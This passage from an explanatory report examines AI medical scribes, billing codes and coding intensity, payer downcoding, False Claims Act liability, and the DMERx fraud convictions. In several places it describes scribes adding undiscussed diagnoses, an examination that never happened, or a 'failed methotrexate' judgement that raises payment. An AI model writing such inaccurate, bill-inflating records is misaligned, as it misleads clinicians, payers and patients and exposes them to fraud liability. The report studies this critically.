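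An investigator can't simply recreate the draft, because a scribe given the same visit twice will produce different notes, according to Healthcare Dive. The new draft might include the allergy. If the audio and both model versions still existed, the investigator could run the visit through each version 100 times and compare how often each left out the allergy. FSMB recommends that developers design AI tools so that medical boards can audit them when judging whether a physician met the standard of care. For scribes, that would require keeping at least the draft and the model version.

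Elsayed's advice to limit how long hospitals keep raw audio is reasonable. A recording captures everything said in the room, including remarks about relatives who never agreed to it, and hackers can steal whatever a hospital stores. Topaz and colleagues add that collections of patients' conversations are valuable for developing AI, so a vendor could reuse them in ways patients never expected.

The other records are easier to keep because they add little privacy risk. A draft contains much the same information as the signed note, and a model's version number reveals nothing about the patient. A clinic could keep these with the note and delete the audio after a fixed period unless someone complains. Neil's injury came two months after the visit, so with a 30-day limit, the clinic would have deleted the recording before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

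## Who answers when a signed document produces a false claim

A clinic that deletes its recordings also loses the best evidence of whether it billed for a visit correctly. Neil's note harmed him by leaving something out, but a note can also describe work that nobody did, and the payer may then pay for it.

### How a sentence becomes money

Under fee-for-service, clinicians earn a fee for each visit or procedure. For a returning patient, the visit codes run from 99211 to 99215. Since 2021, the code has depended on how long the visit took or how complex the medical decisions were.

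One sentence in Joan's note can determine the billing level. The visit would usually support 99213 if the note says her arthritis is stable on methotrexate, and 99214 if it says the drug isn't controlling her arthritis and she needs another. Joan's eight swollen joints justify the higher code, but "stable" and "not controlled" are both judgements, and the payer wasn't at the visit to check them.

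Medicare prices each service in relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the work and expense involved. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, calculate that 1.81 extra RVUs a week earn a physician $3,044 a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. One RVU is therefore worth

$3,044 ÷ (1.81 × 52) ≈ $32.34

Suppose 99214 carries 1.1 more RVUs than 99213. At Medicare's rate, the sentence about Joan's arthritis would add about $36 to the bill, and if she owed 20%, she would pay about $7 of that. A clinician who billed one visit a day at the higher level would bring in about $7,900 more over 220 working days.

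Medicare Advantage ties payment to clinical notes differently, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky explain in *Policy brief* (2025). The government pays the private plan for each member, and pays more when the member's recorded diagnoses raise their risk score. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the base payment is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to the score. Recording it brings the plan $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, even if the patient gets no extra care. At these figures, one invented diagnosis costs Medicare as much as 67 visits billed one level too high. The clinic gains only if its contract gives it a share of the plan's money.

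### Billing after clinics adopted scribes

Coding intensity is the number of diagnoses and the level of service that clinicians bill for similar patients. Holmgren and colleagues provide the best evidence on how scribes affect it. They studied about 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at UCSF between January 2023 and April 2025, and compared how billing changed for the 698 who adopted a scribe and the 867 who didn't.

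Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than they otherwise would have and saw 0.80 more patients. UCSF gives these increases as 5.8% and 2.8%, so extra visits probably account for about half of the RVU gain. The average visit also brought in 0.04 more RVUs (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07), worth about $1.29. If billing a visit one level higher adds 1.1 RVUs, moving about four visits in 100 up one level would produce that increase.

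Physicians chose whether to use the scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the study couldn't measure. Payers denied adopters' claims no more often than before, but this is weak evidence that the bills were right, because payers approve many claims without reading the note.

Figures from vendors and their customers are mostly larger:

| Setting | Change with an AI scribe | Where the figure comes from |
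|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 5.8% more RVUs a week | University researchers, with a comparison group |
| Riverside Health, Virginia | 11% more work RVUs, 14% more diagnoses that raise risk scores per visit | Blog of the vendor, Abridge |
| Texas Oncology | 4.1 diagnoses per visit, up from 3.0 | A 2024 study at the practice |
| A multihospital system | 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits | A report on the vendor Suki's product |

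PHTI, citing the Suki report, says the last of these systems gained $1,004 per clinician per month, or about $12,000 a year. That is four times the UCSF figure and six times the $167 a month that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated. The Suki and UCSF figures may use different payment rates, and vendors also have a reason to publicize their most profitable customers.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

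These increases are too large to attribute to scribes alone. Most clinics adopted scribes only towards the end of the period, and the rules for choosing a level changed midway through. Trilliant Health had no comparison group, but its own earlier analysis found that code 99214 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physicians' offices generally between 2018 and 2023. Much of the shift therefore probably also happened at practices without scribes.

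The effect may grow as more clinicians use the software. According to GAO, the federal government's audit office, the share of surveyed clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Axios reports that insurers and health systems in PHTI's working group agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025, but that good data for that year are not yet available.

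### Fuller capture or inflation?

The higher bills could reflect work that clinicians did but previously under-recorded or underbilled. Dai and colleagues write that busy clinicians often omit longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was. Trilliant Health adds that some may have billed too little for fear of breaking fraud laws. A scribe that records everything said in the room would correct for these habits and lead to a legitimate increase in revenue.

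A scribe might instead inflate the record by listing a condition that someone mentioned but nobody treated, or by describing a routine decision as a difficult one. The clinician then accepts the wording along with the rest of the note.

Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between vendors or between physicians at unrelated health systems, but bills can rise without one. If the same software suggests the same generous wording to thousands of hurried clinicians, billing codes will rise at every hospital that uses it.

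An audit could compare recordings of visits with the signed notes and billing codes. If the AI scribe is simply documenting more of the care that was given, auditors would hear the clinician deal with the added diagnoses. They should also check whether underbilled visits became rarer without an increase in overbilled ones. Ordinary mistakes would raise some bills and lower others, so a scribe whose mistakes nearly always raise the bill deserves suspicion.

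The treatment patients receive is another clue to whether a claim is false. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, analysed hospital stays, where added diagnoses can move a patient into a more expensive billing category. It estimated that rising coding intensity cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI*. At the hospitals where coding rose fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, but patients' use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations was similar or lower.

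That pattern looks more like inflated coding than more complete coding. However, a patient can have mild anaemia that needs no transfusion, and the analysis covers hospital coding in general, not scribes. Both insurers and hospitals have money at stake. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls claims that AI has raised costs through coding "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing population.

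A hospital could get a clearer answer by giving AI scribes to randomly chosen clinicians and turning on billing suggestions for only half of them. Independent coders could check every bill against the recording. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes and spending, which should at least improve on data from single health systems.

Even accurate notes would raise costs if payers kept their prices the same. A payer would pay $36 more for a visit that was better described but neither longer nor more useful. PHTI quotes an insurer's representative who expects costs to "explode unless we bring prices down".

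### How payers have responded

Some payers have started reducing codes automatically, a practice called downcoding. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. Other insurers compare each clinician's codes with those of peers with similar patients.

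Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after clinicians objected and states scrutinized them, according to PHTI. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. Existing laws that require a clinician to review denials may not apply, because a payer that downcodes a visit still accepts that the patient needed it.

Downcoding can penalize physicians who don't use AI scribes. A rural physician who types short, honest notes and bills 99214 correctly could lose $36 a visit because scribes elsewhere have made that code more common. PHTI notes that clinics without AI tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the temporary gains and still face the lower rates that follow.

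The government already reduces Medicare Advantage payments to offset rising coding intensity, and Dai and colleagues expect larger reductions if AI adds more diagnoses. A general reduction protects the budget, but it applies equally to plans with accurate records and plans with inflated ones. Members of PHTI's workshop suggested cutting the price of high-level visits at practices whose coding levels suddenly rise, and requiring clinics to disclose when they use AI for coding. The price cut is better targeted than a general reduction, but it would still penalize a practice that had only stopped underbilling.

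### What counts as knowing

Payers can recover money through downcoding without showing that a clinician did wrong, but the federal False Claims Act applies only to those who knowingly submit a false claim for government money or cause someone else to submit one. They owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The minimum penalty is now more than $10,000, so a $36 overcharge could in principle cost a clinic hundreds of times what it gained. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay.

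"Knowingly" covers three states of mind:

- Actual knowledge: the person knows that the claim is false.
- Deliberate ignorance: the person knows there is a substantial risk that it is false and avoids finding out.
- Reckless disregard: the person knows there is a substantial and unjustified risk that it is false and submits it anyway.

The government doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud, but an honest mistake isn't enough for liability. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. The Court left open whether a defendant who never noticed an obvious risk could still count as reckless.

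National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* explains that clinics remain responsible for their claims whether or not AI drafted the notes and codes. They may have to repay money they received for an unsupported claim, but whether the claim also violates the False Claims Act depends partly on what they knew.

### Four people and organizations behind a false claim

An AI scribe might write "diabetes, poorly controlled" in the note of a Medicare patient who came in about a sore shoulder, even though nobody discussed the patient's diabetes. That phrase would raise the visit's billing code from 99213 to 99214.

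A physician who reads the draft carefully but misses the sentence has made an honest mistake. The claim is still false, and the clinic must repay the $36 once it discovers the error, but the physician did not act knowingly. That could change if the physician had already deleted the same sentence from a dozen other notes, because they would then know that the scribe tends to add it.

A physician who never reads the drafts faces a greater risk of liability. If the physician knows from training or experience that scribes invent diagnoses, signing everything unread looks like reckless disregard. Avoiding the drafts so as not to find problems is deliberate ignorance. A log showing that the physician signed each note within three seconds would help to prove either. If the note also says "I have reviewed this text", the physician knows that this statement is false, but the government would still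 have to show that it mattered to payment.

The physician's best defence would be evidence that the risk was small. A clinic that stopped reading one narrow category of documents after hundreds of clean audits has not ignored the risk in the same way as a physician who stopped reading without any audits. But the audits would have to cover the kind of error that produced the false claim. An audit of authorization requests, for example, would be little evidence that diagnoses in visit notes are accurate.

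Through audits, a hospital can know more about its billing errors than any of its clinicians does. Suppose it audits 200 visits billed as 99214 and finds that 24 of them, or 12%, should have been billed as 99213. If it bills Medicare for 50,000 such visits a year, it can expect about 6,000 overcharges, worth $216,000. A hospital that sees these audit results and changes nothing would struggle to claim that the next year's overcharges were honest mistakes. It must also repay past overpayments, generally within 60 days of identifying them, and knowingly keeping the money can itself violate the False Claims Act.

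A hospital that already has reason to suspect a problem cannot safely avoid audits altogether. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing recordings with signed notes at random, and using software settings that prevent clinicians from accepting diagnoses and billing codes automatically. The sums can be very large when diagnoses affect payment for whole populations. According to Trilliant Health, Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve the Justice Department's allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage.

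The Act also covers those who cause false claims, so the vendor can be liable even though it signs nothing and submits no claims. Much depends on how the software's prompts are worded. "You discussed the patient's diabetes; should it be in the note?" reminds the physician of something that happened, while "Add poorly controlled diabetes to support level 4" encourages the physician to write whatever pays more. Advertising higher revenue doesn't prove wrongdoing, because clinics may legitimately want to bill for everything they do. Stronger evidence would be that the vendor kept the prompts after internal tests showed they often produced unsupported codes. A contract requiring clinicians to review all output would protect the vendor less if the vendor knew they were accepting the prompts unread.

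### The DMERx prosecutions

Before AI scribes became common, software was already filling in medical documents for doctors to sign without review. The Department of Justice's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Convicted of $1B Fraud Conspiracy* describes a scheme, proved by prosecutors at trial, that used Power Mobility Doctor Rx (DMERx), an internet platform that generated doctors' orders for orthotic braces, pain creams and other items.

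Misleading mailers, television advertisements and calls from offshore call centres persuaded hundreds of thousands of Medicare patients to accept items they didn't need. DMERx generated the orders, and companies posing as telemedicine providers paid doctors to sign them after a brief telephone call or no contact. Suppliers and pharmacies paid bribes for the signed orders, then used the orders to bill Medicare and other insurers more than $1 billion.

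The orders were valuable because a doctor's signature on one certifies medical necessity. Medicare pays for a brace only if the patient needs it, so a claim can be false even if the supplier delivered the brace it billed for. The DMERx orders also stated that a doctor had examined the patient. In one case, an undercover agent posed as a patient, and the order listed tests that a doctor can perform only in person. The doctor had never spoken to the agent, according to the Department of Justice's *Owner of Health Care Software Company Convicted*.

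In June 2025, a federal jury convicted Gary Cox, the chief executive of DMERx, of three counts of health care fraud and three counts of conspiracy involving fraud, kickbacks and false statements. The Department of Justice's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison and ordered to repay more than $452 million. In May 2026, another jury convicted Brett Blackman, whose company HealthSplash had bought DMERx in 2017. The department said Medicare and other insurers paid more than $360 million in its announcements about Cox, but raised that figure to more than $450 million in its announcement about Blackman.

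Neither man signed the medical orders, so the verdicts show that people who run the software can be held responsible for false documents even when a doctor approves each one. They also show that a signature doesn't protect anyone if everyone involved knows it doesn't represent a review.

These were criminal cases about deliberate fraud, so they offer limited guidance to a clinic that relies too heavily on its scribe. Cox and Blackman arranged bribes and hid them behind sham contracts. Their group also removed what one member called "dangerous words" from the orders because they might have prompted Medicare to audit the suppliers. A tired physician who signs 24 notes unread has usually seen all 24 patients, provided real care and taken no bribe.

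Fraudulent and careless documents can look alike. In the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, a scribe added a physical examination to the note of a telephone consultation. A DMERx order also described an examination that couldn't have happened. Prosecutors could tell fraud from carelessness only by looking outside the document, at payments, messages and what the signers knew.

### If "failed methotrexate" was untrue

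Suppose an authorization request for Joan, a 68-year-old Medicare patient, says that she "failed methotrexate". In fact, she forgot most of her tablets and never had a proper trial of the drug. The software treated gaps in her prescriptions as a sign that the drug had failed. Her plan approves adalimumab, and the pharmacy dispenses it and submits the claim.

The pharmacy relied on an approval and had no reason to doubt it. The rheumatologist didn't submit the claim but could still be held responsible for causing it, because the plan would not have paid without the signed request.

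The word "failed" expresses a judgement, so it is harder to prove false than a wrong date. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), a case about hospice patients, a federal appeals court held that a reasonable disagreement between physicians does not make a clinical opinion false. But the court added that an opinion can be false if the physician doesn't hold it or gave it without looking into the patient's condition. Other appeals courts have been more willing to let a jury weigh one physician's opinion against another's.

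If the rheumatologist asked Joan about her tablets, believed her when she said she took them, and signed, the statement was wrong but honest. If the rheumatologist signed without reading the request, the word "failed" was the software's guess rather than the rheumatologist's opinion. Whether signing was reckless would depend on what the rheumatologist knew about such guesses. The vendor's conduct would be hardest to defend if it had made "failed" the default answer because requests with that word were approved more often.

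If Joan were still 58 and privately insured, the False Claims Act wouldn't apply, because the claim would involve no federal money. Her insurer could still seek repayment or allege insurance fraud.

The rheumatologist's position could also change after the approval. Six months later, Joan mentions that she used to forget to take her methotrexate, and the rheumatologist writes this in her note. The software then drafts the request to renew adalimumab and copies "failed methotrexate" from the earlier request. A rheumatologist who remembers the conversation and signs anyway has actual knowledge that the statement is false.
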